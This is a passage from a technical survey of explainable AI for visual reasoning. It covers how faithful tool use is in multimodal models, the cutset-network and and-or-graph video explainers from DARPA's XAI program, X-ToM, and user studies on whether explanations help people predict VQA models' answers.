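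In these systems, the answer is whatever the program returns, so an error in one step can change it. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) gives an example in which a program used a VQA model to check whether each of two photographs showed popsicles. The model was wrong about both, and the program returned "True". After further training corrected the mistake, the program correctly returned "False". However, these programs do not explain why a VQA model gave a particular answer.

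The program also doesn't explain the answer when it fails and another model answers instead. *PropTest* (2024), which adds automatic checks to generated programs, uses a fall-back model to handle errors. On RefCOCO+, a task of locating described objects, 7.6 percent of ViperGPT's programs and 19.8 percent of PropTest's produced errors. *VisualCoding* (2026) returns a program's output as the answer only if it passes checks of validity and scope.

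Many recent models instead "think with images". They call a tool, such as a crop or a short program, receive the result and then write the answer themselves. This design doesn't force the answer to depend on the tool's result. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models on questions about small objects in large photographs, and used GPT-4o to judge whether any of the crops contained the object in question. At least one crop did in only 57 percent of the cases that DeepEyes answered correctly, and in 43 percent of those that Pixel-Reasoner answered correctly.

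Hou and colleagues then trained their own model, CodeV, with an additional reward for useful tool results. Its rate of relevant crops was roughly 1.3 to 2 times that of the other models that regularly used tools, and its accuracy was similar or better. The reward came from a judge given nearly the same question as the evaluation, so some of this gain is expected. Even when a crop is relevant, the model may not have used it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports that DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV call tools on more than 94 percent of questions, yet zooming in raises their accuracy by at most 3.0 points and sometimes lowers it.

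Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, intervened on the tool results of DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to process images. Of the problems solved with tools, 93.2 percent for DeepEyesV2 and 96.0 percent for Thyme were also solved by the same model without tools or by a similar model trained without them. The tools were therefore rarely necessary, but a model could still rely on a tool for a problem it could solve another way.

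The more direct test kept the model's code but replaced the returned result with an empty placeholder. DeepEyesV2's accuracy rose from 82.20 to 83.77 percent on V*, a visual search benchmark, and fell only from 88.08 to 87.08 percent on ChartQA, which has questions about charts. Keeping the result and removing the code lowered ChartQA accuracy to 80.24 percent. For DeepEyesV2, writing the code seems to matter more than what the code returns, so a user who assumes the program produced the answer would often be wrong. Thyme's scores also changed little, but this is less informative because Thyme seldom calls a tool.

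These experiments used small open models. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) analyses about 224,000 tool calls by five models, including GPT-6 Astra, and compares each model's accuracy with and without tools on the same questions. It describes its results for individual tools as correlational because the models chose when to use each tool. These results therefore don't show whether a particular tool output determined an answer.

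## Video events explained by logic and grammar models

Module networks and visual programs build a new sequence of steps for each question. Two teams in the XAI program instead described every video in one fixed structure and answered questions from it. The University of Texas at Dallas used a probabilistic model of which actions, objects and places occur together, and UCLA used a grammar that breaks events into parts. In both, a detector first labels things in the images, and a more readable model then combines the labels. For video, the second model has to combine labels across frames, because one frame of a worker holding a crate doesn't show whether the truck is being loaded or unloaded.

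### Labels for every frame

*Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos using Deep Learning and Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Roy, Nourani and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the Dallas system. The system answers yes-or-no questions about videos of one person cooking or working in a laboratory. It represents an activity as an action, an object and a location, such as (cut, carrot, cutting board).

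The lower layer is GoogLeNet, an image classifier retrained to decide which of 28 labels apply to each frame of a cooking video. It processes each frame separately, so it may detect a carrot, miss it in the next frame and detect it again in the one after. The upper layer treats these labels as noisy readings, estimates the true labels and answers the question.

This upper layer has to assign probabilities to combinations of labels. With 28 yes-or-no labels, there are 2²⁸ combinations, or about 268 million. A Bayesian network stores these probabilities compactly by recording which labels depend directly on which others, but calculating an exact answer from it can take time that grows exponentially with the number of labels. The Dallas team therefore used tractable probabilistic logic models, whose structure keeps such calculations manageable. According to Gunning and Aha, this family includes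 decision trees and cutset networks. The team used cutset networks for the videos.

### Cutset networks

The top of a cutset network is a tree that splits on one label at a time and gives each branch a probability. After a few splits, each path ends in a small Bayesian network over the remaining labels, in which every label depends directly on at most one other. The probability of a complete combination y is

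P(y) = (product of the branch probabilities on its path) × P_end(remaining labels)

where P_end is the small network at the end of the path.

The exact calculation is fast because the small networks contain no loops. The software starts with the labels that no others depend on, adds up the probabilities for their two values, and passes the result to the label they depend on. It repeats this up to the top of the tree. Taking the larger value instead of the sum gives the most probable combination. Either calculation takes time proportional to the size of the network.

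To learn the tree from labelled frames, the software picks the label that carries the most information about the others, divides the frames by that label's value and repeats this on each part. It stops when few frames remain or the path reaches a set length. Without the length limit, the tree could split on all 28 labels, which would require a path for every combination of their values.

In a conditional cutset network, the probabilities depend on GoogLeNet's labels for the frame. A small classifier, for example a logistic regression, computes each one:

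P(label = yes) = σ(w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if GoogLeNet detected label i and 0 if it did not, and the w's are learned weights.

### One question with three labels

Roy and colleagues illustrate the system with the labels "eat", "cut" and "carrot". Suppose the tree splits only on "carrot", and its classifier has a constant of −1.4 and a weight of 3.6 for GoogLeNet's "carrot" label. When GoogLeNet detects a carrot, the probability of a carrot is σ(2.2) = 0.90.

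If there is a carrot, the probability of cutting is 0.8, and the probability of eating is 0.05 when the person is cutting and 0.9 otherwise. If there is no carrot, the three figures are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Multiplying along each path gives the eight combinations:

| | Carrot | No carrot |
|---|---|---|
| Cut, not eat | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| Cut and eat | 0.036 | 0.005 |
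| Eat, not cut | 0.162 | 0.020 |
| Neither | 0.018 | 0.030 |

The system answers yes to the question "Does the person cut a carrot?" because the most probable combination matches it. It supports the answer with a ranked list of combinations, here "cut, carrot" at 0.684, "eat, carrot" at 0.162 and "cut" alone at 0.045. It also scores each component by summing the probabilities of all the combinations that contain it: 0.90 for "carrot", 0.77 for "cut" and 0.22 for "eat".

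Now suppose GoogLeNet misses the carrot in the next frame. The probability of a carrot falls to σ(−1.4) = 0.20, and "cut" without a carrot becomes the most probable combination, at 0.36. To correct errors like this, the dynamic conditional cutset network also uses the labels of the previous frame:

P(y¹, …, yᵀ | x¹, …, xᵀ) = P(y¹ | x¹) × Πₜ P(yᵗ | xᵗ, yᵗ⁻¹), for t from 2 to T

where yᵗ stands for the true labels of frame t and xᵗ for GoogLeNet's. If a carrot in the previous frame adds 3 to the classifier's sum, the probability of a carrot in this frame is σ(1.6) = 0.83, and "cut, carrot" returns to the top with 0.63. The same rule could keep a carrot in the labels for a few frames after the person had put it away.

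Exact calculation applies only to a single frame once the previous frame's labels are fixed. For a whole video it is intractable in general, so the system approximates it by drawing 100 samples of the first frame's labels and extending each one frame by frame. The samples use GoogLeNet's labels only up to the current frame, so a later, clear view of the carrot doesn't correct an earlier mistake.

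### How the system answers "why"

The system groups neighbouring frames with the same most probable labels into segments. In Roy and colleagues' illustration, "cut, carrot" is the most probable activity in the first three of five frames and "eat, carrot" in the last two. When a user asks whether the person eats a carrot, the system answers yes and marks the last two frames below the video. The user can click the segment to play it and see its ranked combinations and component scores.

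When the answer is "no", the system shows the nearest matches. If nobody takes a knife from the drawer, it might show someone taking a peeler from the drawer or a knife from the cupboard. If no segment matches two of the three components, it looks for one that matches one.

These explanations come from the same probabilities as the answer, so they accurately reflect the upper layer's output. But the display doesn't show how the upper layer reached those probabilities. In the example, the user would see a score of 0.83 for "carrot", but not that GoogLeNet had missed the carrot and the upper layer had restored it from the previous frame. The interface also doesn't show the cutset network's branches and weights, though researchers can inspect them.

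### Accuracy on cooking and laboratory videos

The cooking videos come from TACoS (Textually Annotated Cooking Scenes). The wet-lab videos, which have 57 labels, show technicians following three protocols with hazardous chemicals.

The Jaccard index is the number of labels that are both predicted and true, divided by the number that are predicted, true or both. If the true labels are "cut", "carrot" and "board", and the system predicts "cut", "orange" and "board", the index is 2/4 = 0.5. Hamming loss is the average fraction of labels that are wrong.

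| Data and measure | GoogLeNet alone | With static cutset network | With dynamic cutset network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, Jaccard (higher is better) | 0.8608 | 0.8559 | 0.8674 |
| Cooking, Hamming loss (lower is better) | 0.1392 | 0.1286 | 0.1160 |
| Wet lab, Jaccard | 0.6299 | 0.7564 | 0.8308 |
| Wet lab, Hamming loss | 0.0142 | 0.0118 | 0.0083 |

The readable layer did not lower accuracy, contrary to the trade-off in DARPA's chart. It barely changed the Jaccard index on the cooking videos but raised it by 20 points on the wet-lab videos. Roy and colleagues suggest that GoogLeNet had more trouble telling test tubes from bottles, which left more errors that context could correct.

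The wet-lab result, however, comes from a single test video, with five for training. The cooking results are also uncertain, because two papers describe the data differently. Roy and colleagues trained on 14 videos and tested on three others. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020) give the same numbers of training and test frames, 60,313 and 9,355, but say both sets came from the same 17 videos. If so, the test would be much easier, because neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical.

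The Hamming loss figures for the cooking dataset are also puzzling. With 28 labels, a loss of 0.1392 would mean almost four wrong labels per frame, which doesn't fit a Jaccard index of 0.86 if only a few labels are true at once. Roy and colleagues may have calculated the loss differently for the two datasets.

### True and false explanations

Nourani and colleagues tested the cooking system on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 160 workers, 40 in each of four groups. One group had only the video player. The second also saw the system's answers, the third saw the answers with their explanations, and the fourth saw the answers with explanations taken from other questions. Each person answered 20 questions about four videos. The researchers chose the questions so that the system answered 16 correctly, because at its normal accuracy people would have seen too few errors.

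People with the true explanations were faster and made fewer mistakes than people who saw only the answers or had no help from the system. The answers alone brought no significant improvement over the video player. People with false explanations answered faster than people without explanations but made more mistakes. They also agreed with the system less often, although its answers were the same. Nourani and colleagues conclude that these users had stopped trusting the system and rejected its answers quickly.

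The researchers made sure that the false explanations didn't mark useful parts of the video by chance, so these explanations were also implausible. The study therefore shows that people notice and react to explanations that don't fit what they see. It doesn't show how people react when an explanation fits the scene but misdescribes what the model relied on, like the sentence about the crate when the model relied on yellow lines.

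Roy and colleagues later published more detailed figures for 78 people, apparently the same two groups, one of which saw the answers with true explanations and the other with no explanations. The table gives mistakes as a percentage of all questions.

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| User rejected a correct answer | 5.39 | 9.38 |
| User accepted a wrong answer | 4.34 | 3.75 |
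| All mistakes | 9.74 | 13.12 |

The whole improvement came from people accepting more of the system's correct answers. When the system was wrong, people followed it about 22 percent of the time with explanations and 19 percent without, which was not a significant difference. This result doesn't support the 2020 paper's suggestion that explanations helped people identify the system's errors.

Users took 517 seconds on average with explanations and 986 without. The 2023 paper labels these as times per question, but its plot ends at 80 seconds, so they are probably totals for the 20 questions. Much of the time saved may come from the links to video segments, which let users jump to the relevant moment. The links are useful to someone reviewing hours of film, even if that person learns nothing about the model from them.

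In a second task, all participants who had seen the system's answers predicted its answers to 20 new questions about new videos. The groups given true, false and no explanations did not differ significantly on this task, although people had been better at checking an answer when they could see a true explanation.

### First impressions

Users who see a system's errors early may judge it differently from those who see them late. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*. They recruited 116 university students and analysed data from 110. Each student searched 30 cooking videos to check whether kitchen staff followed a list of rules, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards".

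Four rules involved things the model recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. A ninth rule checked whether the students were paying attention. About half the students began with the model's strengths and the rest with its weaknesses. In each group, some saw explanations and others did not.

Students who saw the model's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules (F(1, 106) = 6.55, p < 0.05). The effect was modest, and order accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in mistakes. These students also underestimated how well the model recognised the things it was good at, and were less confident in those estimates. Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression led people to rely on the model too much, while a bad one led them to check for themselves but underrate the model.

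The researchers expected explanations to weaken the effect of order and improve performance and understanding. They found no significant effect of explanations on mistakes, and no sign that explanations changed how order affected mistakes. Students with explanations did need fewer searches per rule, and they found the marked video segments more helpful than the ranked combinations or component scores.

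The students also predicted whether the system would match particular frames to a query. Their accuracy was 59.9 percent with explanations and 60.1 percent without, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the students who saw explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is harmful for an analyst who has to decide when to doubt a system.

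Nourani and colleagues suggest that designers use early training to control which successes and errors people see first. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to differences in users' backgrounds.

### Events as a grammar

UCLA's system works out the structure of an event using an and-or graph, a kind of grammar for scenes and events. An "and" node splits something into parts that must all be present, and an "or" node lists alternatives from which the system chooses one. Once the system has made every choice and matched the parts to the video, it has a parse graph, which records one interpretation.

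Suppose a worker moves a crate from the ground into a truck. The top of the graph is an "or" node for "load the crate", with the alternatives "by hand" and "by forklift". Each alternative is an "and" node. Loading by hand consists of lifting, carrying, and setting down, while loading by forklift consists of raising the forks, driving, and lowering the forks.

The grammar might give "by hand" a prior probability of 0.6 and "by forklift" 0.4. A simple score multiplies the prior by the detector's score for each part:

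- By hand: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.216
- By forklift: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0024

The system chooses "by hand" and builds a parse graph like this:

| Part | Time | Space | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0–2 seconds | Worker beside the crate, both hands on it | The crate leaves the ground |
| Carry | 2–5 seconds | Crate in the worker's arms, approaching the truck | The crate moves with the worker |
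| Set down | 5–6 seconds | Crate on the floor of the truck | The crate is now in the truck |

Reversing the order of the parts and their positions would give an unloading event, although many single frames would look the same.

According to Gunning and Aha, the UCLA system gives explanations at three levels. The first shows how parts and context led to a conclusion, along with the system's confidence at each node. In the example, a user would see that "set down", at 0.5, is the weakest part of the evidence. The second level uses the causal part of the graph to predict what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The third uses utility to explain why the system made certain decisions.

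An answer at the second level may describe the scene rather than the system. "If the worker had not lifted the crate, it would still be on the ground" is true of the yard, but a user can't learn from it whether the system would still have answered "loading". UCLA's fault-lines explain the system more directly by identifying which concepts to add or remove to change a classifier's output.

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that and-or graphs give a good overview of an event's structure, but object that the graphs can't efficiently calculate, for example, the probability that someone slices an orange in the seventh interval of a video, given that they took it from the fridge in the second. The dynamic cutset network was meant to answer such questions, although it too can only approximate the answer.

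### X-ToM: explanations chosen for one user

A parse graph may contain more detail than a person needs, so Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019) built X-ToM, a system that chooses what to show next based on what the user seems to know. The name refers to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others perceive and believe. The researchers tested the method on still photographs of people, so the results don't cover events in video.

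The underlying and-or graph describes the human body, its poses and its actions. The system can find a body part in three ways:

- α: detect it directly from the image, without context.
- β: infer it from its own parts, such as the upper body from the torso and arms.
- γ: infer it from the larger part it belongs to, such as the right leg from the outline of the lower body.

X-ToM uses three parse graphs. One records the system's interpretation of the photograph, another estimates what the user has understood of it, and the third estimates what the user believes the system can detect.

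In the first phase, the user sees a blurred photograph and has to decide, for example, whether a person is walking or running. The user picks questions such as "Where is the left arm?" from a list. The system answers by sharpening a circular area of the photograph, which Akula and colleagues call a bubble. After each question, the system updates its estimate of what the user knows, using how often that question and that sequence of bubbles occurred in earlier games. An LSTM then chooses the body part, size and sharpness of the next bubble, and which of the three inference processes it illustrates.

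The LSTM learned by reinforcement learning from games with about 2,400 Mechanical Turk workers. The reward after i bubbles was

r = (1/i) exp(s × c × f / C)

where s is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, c is the user's confidence, f is the user's satisfaction and C is the total cost of the bubbles. The cost of a bubble falls as it reveals more. By the paper's formula, the smallest and least sharp bubble costs about 0.34 and the largest and sharpest about 0.14. The cost term therefore favours large bubbles, although Akula and colleagues warn that these can distract people and obscure what the system detected.

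To test the estimate of the user's knowledge, the researchers trained a version without it.

| Choice of bubbles | Games | User solved the task | Average number of bubbles |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ToM | 500 | 81.3% | 10.5 |
| Without the estimate of the user's knowledge | 500 | 77.1% | 28 |
| Chosen by three graduate students | 100 | 78.9% | 6 |

The estimate made the dialogue much shorter and left the success rate about the same. The students' choices led to even shorter dialogues, so X-ToM was not yet as efficient as people. This phase measures how quickly someone can recognise a blurred picture, and a sharper view of the legs would help them do that even if the system had never used the legs.

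### Justified trust

The second phase tests what the user has learned about the system. The user sees new, sharp photographs and predicts which body parts the system will detect and which it will miss. Akula and colleagues score the predictions with two fractions:

Justified positive trust = parts detected that the user expected it to detect / all parts detected

Justified negative trust = parts missed that the user expected it to miss / all parts missed

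They calculate both measures for each of the three inference processes, add the results and average over games. Suppose the system detects eight parts and misses two. If the user correctly expects six of the detections and one of the misses, justified positive trust is 6/8 = 0.75 and justified negative trust is 1/2 = 0.5. A third measure, reliance, is the share of all the user's predictions that are right, here 7/10. A user who trusted the system blindly and expected it to detect every part would score 1 for positive trust and 0 for negative trust.

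Despite their names, these metrics measure how well users can predict the system's behavior, not how much they trust it or whether they use its answers. They are more relevant to DARPA's aims than satisfaction ratings because users have to anticipate the system's failures as well as its successes.

In the main study, 120 people from a university psychology pool used X-ToM, saw only the system's answers, or saw the answers with heatmaps. The X-ToM group scored significantly higher on all three measures (p < 0.01). The heatmap group did no better than the group that saw only answers. People also rated X-ToM's explanations as more useful, sufficient and detailed. The groups didn't differ significantly in how quickly they answered or in their ratings of confidence, understandability, accuracy or consistency.

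This is better evidence of predictability than the cooking studies found, but the comparison favoured X-ToM. The test covered the α, β and γ processes, which X-ToM's bubbles illustrated and the heatmaps did not. The dialogue was also interactive, unlike the heatmaps, so the study can't show whether people learned from the interaction, the three processes or the estimate of what they knew. Including the version without that estimate in the trust study would have separated the estimate's effect from the other two.

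In another experiment, with eight people over several sessions, reliance improved significantly after about 2.5 sessions for direct detection and about 4.5 for the β and γ processes. So even with tailored explanations, people needed repeated practice to learn how the system used context. The successor, *CX-ToM*, presents the same 120-person comparison alongside its work on fault-lines.

### Where the explanation stops

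Both systems can show how they combined their detections, but neither explains why it made those detections. If GoogLeNet outputs "carrot" for anything orange and long, the cutset network may report "cut, carrot" with high confidence and display a plausible segment. The explanation would faithfully describe the cutset network but omit the cause of the error, which lies in GoogLeNet.

X-ToM has the same limit. In its 500 test games, 55.3 percent of the bubbles illustrated direct detection, where the explanation ends at a part the system found from image features. These bubbles show where the part is, but not which features made the detector respond.

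Roy and colleagues treat the neural network as a noisy sensor. The cutset network learns how GoogLeNet's labels differ from the true ones, corrects some of the errors and reports the remaining uncertainty. They also argue that their explanations are faithful because the same model produces both the answer and the explanation, unlike methods that explain a network with a separate model or procedure. Developers can replace GoogLeNet with a better network and keep the same upper layer.

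This works well for errors that follow from context or show up in the labels. Roy and colleagues give the example of a user who notices that "orange" is often the second choice after "carrot" and infers that the system confuses things of the same colour. But the lists can reveal confusion only between labels in the vocabulary. If the network relied on a particular chopping board that always appeared with carrots, and the board had no label of its own, the explanation would not reveal it. A user would need a heatmap of the "carrot" score or a test that covers the board.

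The detector is trained on each label directly, so "cut" and "carrot" have clearer meanings than the steps of a module network trained only on final answers. Researchers can also measure how often each label is right. However, this training requires labelled video. TACoS has hand-made labels for the action, objects and location in every frame, and the Dallas system used almost 70,000 of these frames. The wet-lab collection had 12 videos, but the researchers could use only the six that had labels.

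Even so, the vocabulary was small. The survey *Video Description* (2018) lists 127 videos in TACoS. Roy and colleagues used 17 of them, which show one person performing simple activities, and limited the labels to 28. To answer questions about a new ingredient, developers would have to label more frames and retrain both layers. An and-or graph also needs a set of parts and relations, and X-ToM's users could ask only about concepts in the graph.

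### The methods since the program ended

Neither design became a common way to explain video recognition. Roy and colleagues' 2023 paper, published two years after the program ended, still describes a prototype with GoogLeNet as its detector. They proposed adding newer networks that process several frames together, and supporting questions about counts and about whether someone followed a recipe correctly. XAITK's *Explainable Video Activity Recognition Demo* works only with questions and videos chosen in advance.

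*CaptainCook4D* (2023) is a dataset for understanding errors in procedural activities. Such errors matter when checking whether someone has followed a recipe or a laboratory protocol. Vision-language models can take free-form questions about video without a fixed list of labels, but they don't have to derive their answers from an explicit record of actions, objects and times.

Visual programs still combine a readable upper part with opaque detectors. They can handle questions that nobody planned for, unlike a cutset network with 28 labels. But a language model generates a program's steps anew for each question, whereas the cutset network's probabilities come from labelled videos and stay the same across questions.

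## Whether explanations help people predict the system

DARPA's definition of explainable AI requires a system to convey how it will behave in the future. Researchers can test this by showing people an image and a question and asking them to predict the system's answer, or whether that answer will be right. Two 2018 studies of VQA models seem to disagree about whether explanations help. Park and colleagues reported that explanations raised people's accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on VQA-X and 29 on ACT-X. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, found no significant benefit.

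### What the explanations gave away

Park and colleagues showed people an image, a question and the correct answer, but not the model's answer, and asked whether the model had answered correctly. The model was right in half the cases, so guessing would score 50 percent. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

| Explanation shown | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.5 |
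| From PJ-X trained on descriptions | 66.5 | 72.5 |
| From PJ-X without the explanation map | 61.5 | 76.5 |
| From the full PJ-X | 70.0 | 80.5 |

PJ-X generates its reason after it has chosen an answer, so the reason can reveal that answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrongly labelled an activity "vacuuming" and gave a matching reason. Someone who knows the correct activity can tell that the model was wrong because the reason describes a different one. If Park and colleagues had shown the predicted answer itself, people could have compared it with the correct one and been right nearly every time. The scores therefore measure how much of the hidden answer the explanation revealed. The larger gain on ACT-X is consistent with this interpretation, because a reason for one of 397 activities usually describes that activity in some detail.

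In ordinary use, by contrast, a user sees the system's answer but doesn't know whether it is correct. An explanation that supports the answer "vacuuming" would then match what is on the screen, and the user would get no warning that the answer might be wrong.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose seven common questions, such as "Is it raining?" and "How many people are there?", and gave each Mechanical Turk worker one question with 100 images. They did not show workers the correct answers. Some workers predicted whether the model would be right, and others tried to pick its exact answer from a list. Workers practiced on the first 50 images and were tested on the last 50. During practice, some workers learned after each prediction what the model had done.

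| | Right or wrong (%) | Exact answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed guess | 58.29 | 31.43 |
| People without feedback | 62.66 | 21.27 |
| People who had feedback during practice | 75.75 | 51.11 |

In the first task, the fixed guess was "right" every time. In the second, it was the model's most common answer to the question. People learned the model's habits from feedback. The model usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the image showed, and it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime". It was also bad at counting and seemed to estimate the number of people from the general layout of the scene.

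Other workers also saw one of three explanations: an attention map over the image and the words of the question, a Grad-CAM map for the model's top answer, or a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five best answers, with the answers left out. None of these significantly changed the workers' accuracy, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

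Only 280 workers took part, spread over two tasks and several conditions, so the study could have missed a small benefit. But the maps contained some information about errors. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted success or failure with 73.14 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent when given ordinary image features instead of the map. The network had far more than 50 examples to learn from, and people may not have had enough practice to learn what the maps meant.

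The two studies are compatible because their participants had different information. Park and colleagues' participants knew the correct answer and received a sentence based on the model's hidden answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' participants had to predict what the model would do from a map of where it attended, which rarely shows the answer. For example, a map that marks the people in a photograph doesn't show whether the model will count three or five.

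### Predicting errors and ranking skills

SRI International's team in the XAI program tested a wider range of explanations. In Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, 90 people predicted whether a VQA model would answer correctly. They formed six groups of 15. The control group saw only the image and the question. The others also saw one of the following:

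- an attention map over image regions
- an attention map over objects
- an attention map that they could redraw to make the model answer again
- boxes, relations between objects and a sentence, all selected with the model's attention
- all of these explanations together

After each prediction, participants in every group saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers. People with explanations predicted better overall. The improvement was significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061).

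This result is more encouraging than Chandrasekaran and colleagues', and it concerns the cases that matter most. The control group completed 4,124 trials, more than any other group, so extra practice can't explain the explanation groups' advantage. However, the researchers used a chi-squared test, which treats every prediction as independent. The 10,513 trials came from only 90 people, so the p-values are probably too small.

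Some of the explanations also contained information the model didn't have. The boxes, relations and sentences came from people's annotations of the photographs, and the system selected those that overlapped with the model's attention. If the model attended to a dog and mistook it for a sheep, the sentence could still correctly mention a dog. The sentence might help someone predict the error, but it wouldn't show what the model had recognised.

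People also rated how helpful each explanation was before they made their prediction. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the model was right, but with less accurate ones when it was wrong, which is when users needed a warning. Explanations as a whole still improved the detection of errors.

Participants who saw every explanation at once did no better than those who saw one kind. In interviews, participants complained of too much information and explanations that contradicted one another. The group that could redraw the attention map was more confident but less accurate than the other explanation groups.

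*The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could learn what a model is generally good at. Participants saw 25 blocks of four questions, one each about an action, an attribute, an object and a count. After each block, they ranked the four types by how well the model seemed to handle them. All participants saw the model's top answers and its confidence, and half also saw its attention map.

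Both models the researchers tested were most accurate on actions and least accurate on counting. The older model scored 81.21 percent on actions and 45.78 percent on counting, while the newer one, which used the language model BERT, scored 88.35 and 60.14 percent. The table shows the final correlation between people's rankings and the model's real performance, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Answers and confidence only | With attention maps |
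|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.757 | 0.805 |
| BERT-based model | 0.611 | 0.921 |

The difference was significant only for the BERT-based model. Each group had just ten people, and the two groups without maps differed by 0.146, so much of the variation may be unrelated to the maps. People also had only four question types to rank, and anyone who already suspected that counting is hard for such models would have part of the order right. If the result holds, maps may help people learn which question types to check even when they can't tell which answers are wrong.

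### The image-guessing game

In *Can You Explain That?*, Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) evaluated SRI's explanations by their effect on how well people played a cooperative game with a VQA model. The model picks a secret photograph from a set of similar ones, and the player tries to identify it by asking the model questions. The model often answers wrongly, so the player has to judge which answers to believe. The XAI program funded both this work and the 90-person study.

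In the controlled version, 69 Mechanical Turk workers played 1,469 games, each with five photographs. Depending on their group, they saw the model's attention maps for all five photographs, its answers to five related questions about each photograph, or both. Sessions with and without explanations alternated.

| Explanation | Games won with it (%) | Games the same workers won without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
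| Attention maps | 66.67 | 64.92 |
| Related questions and answers | 71.48 | 64.54 |
| Both | 69.03 | 63.25 |
| All workers who saw explanations | 69.29 | 64.30 |

Ray and colleagues report an overall gain of 8.14 points over everyone's first session without explanations. The gain is 5 points when compared with all the games that the same workers played without explanations. Attention maps alone had no significant effect, which matches the result of Chandrasekaran and colleagues.

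The related answers helped most. In one game, the model's answer seemed to point to the photograph with the most prominent toilet. Its related answers showed that it also reported a toilet in another photograph, where it had probably mistaken a bath or sink for one. The player asked about a sink next and found the right picture. Related answers are further samples of the model's behaviour, much like the feedback that helped people in the earlier experiment, and don't explain why the model confuses these objects.

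Other workers rated whether each explanation was correct for the secret photograph. Players who received incorrect explanations won less often than players who received none, perhaps because an incorrect explanation made them reject a good answer. Correct explanations did not raise the win rate overall, but they did help when most of the model's answers were wrong (p = 0.013). Correct and incorrect explanations were not assigned at random, so differences between the photographs may account for some of these results.

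In an earlier version with 20 photographs, players could buy explanations for two extra points. They won 47 percent of the games in which they bought at least one and 28 percent of the others. The explanations listed objects the model had detected in the secret photograph, so players may have won more often because they had more clues, without understanding the model any better.

### Four rules about the whole system

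All the explanations so far concern a single answer. The Raytheon BBN team also tested a global explanation, which describes how a system behaves in general. Ferguson and colleagues explored a VQA model's answers to a large set of questions and wrote four rules by hand:

1. If the answer is a sport, an animal or a location, the model is almost always right.
2. If the question requires reading letters or numbers, it is almost always wrong.
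3. It usually gets "how many" questions right if the answer is two, and sometimes if it is one, but is usually wrong otherwise.
4. In other cases, people should use their own judgement, knowing that the model is right slightly more often than wrong.

Mechanical Turk workers then predicted whether the model would answer particular questions correctly. One group saw the rules on every screen, and the control group did not. Both groups learned whether their predictions were right but never saw the model's answers. Accuracy was 61.4 percent in the control group and 63.9 percent with the rules, a small but statistically significant difference.

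The gain may have been small because the rules covered few of the questions, or because the workers had already guessed the rules or didn't apply them. Scoring the rules alone on the same questions would have separated these possibilities. People wrote the rules after studying thousands of results, so the experiment shows that a general description can help somewhat, but not that a system can produce one.

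Ferguson and colleagues write that the static explanations in their team's early work, such as heatmaps and lists of features, had "a limited but mostly positive effect". These explanations helped people estimate a system's competence, but only slightly helped them predict whether it would succeed on a particular example. SRI's results with attention maps were similar.

The team concluded that people should be able to change the system by editing its explanations, but its evidence for this was preliminary. In one experiment, workers tried to improve a detector for a new class of object, such as a type of aircraft, by choosing which of five features should count as evidence against that class. Their choices improved the detector 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random choices. But their mistakes did so much damage that the detector's F1 score changed by only 0.006 on average.

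### People expect the classifier to agree with them

Image classifiers are simpler to test because there is no question to interpret. At Rutgers, another team in the XAI program, researchers treated explanation as a form of teaching. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used a second model to stand in for the person. Bayesian teaching chooses training examples according to how likely they are to lead this model to the classifier's decision:

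P(examples | image, label) ∝ f(label | image, examples)

Here f is the probability that the stand-in, after learning from the examples, gives to the label the classifier chose. Suppose the classifier has labelled a photograph of a barn "flagpole", and the stand-in gives that label a probability of 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on which of three sets of examples it learned from. Dividing each probability by their sum, 1.5, gives 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07 as the chances of choosing each set. Applying the same idea to pixels instead of whole images produces the same heatmaps as RISE.

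In the experiment, people predicted without feedback which of two labels ResNet-50 had given to a photograph. The researchers included twice as many wrong classifications as right ones. The table compares 76 people who saw no explanation with 66 who saw helpful examples and heatmaps. The first row is calculated for a hypothetical person who always recognises the object and expects the classifier to do the same.

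| | All photographs (%) | Classifier right (%) | Classifier wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always expects agreement | 33 | 100 | 0 |
| No explanation | 49.83 | 85.26 | 32.54 |
| Examples and heatmaps | 55.04 | 78.90 | 43.98 |

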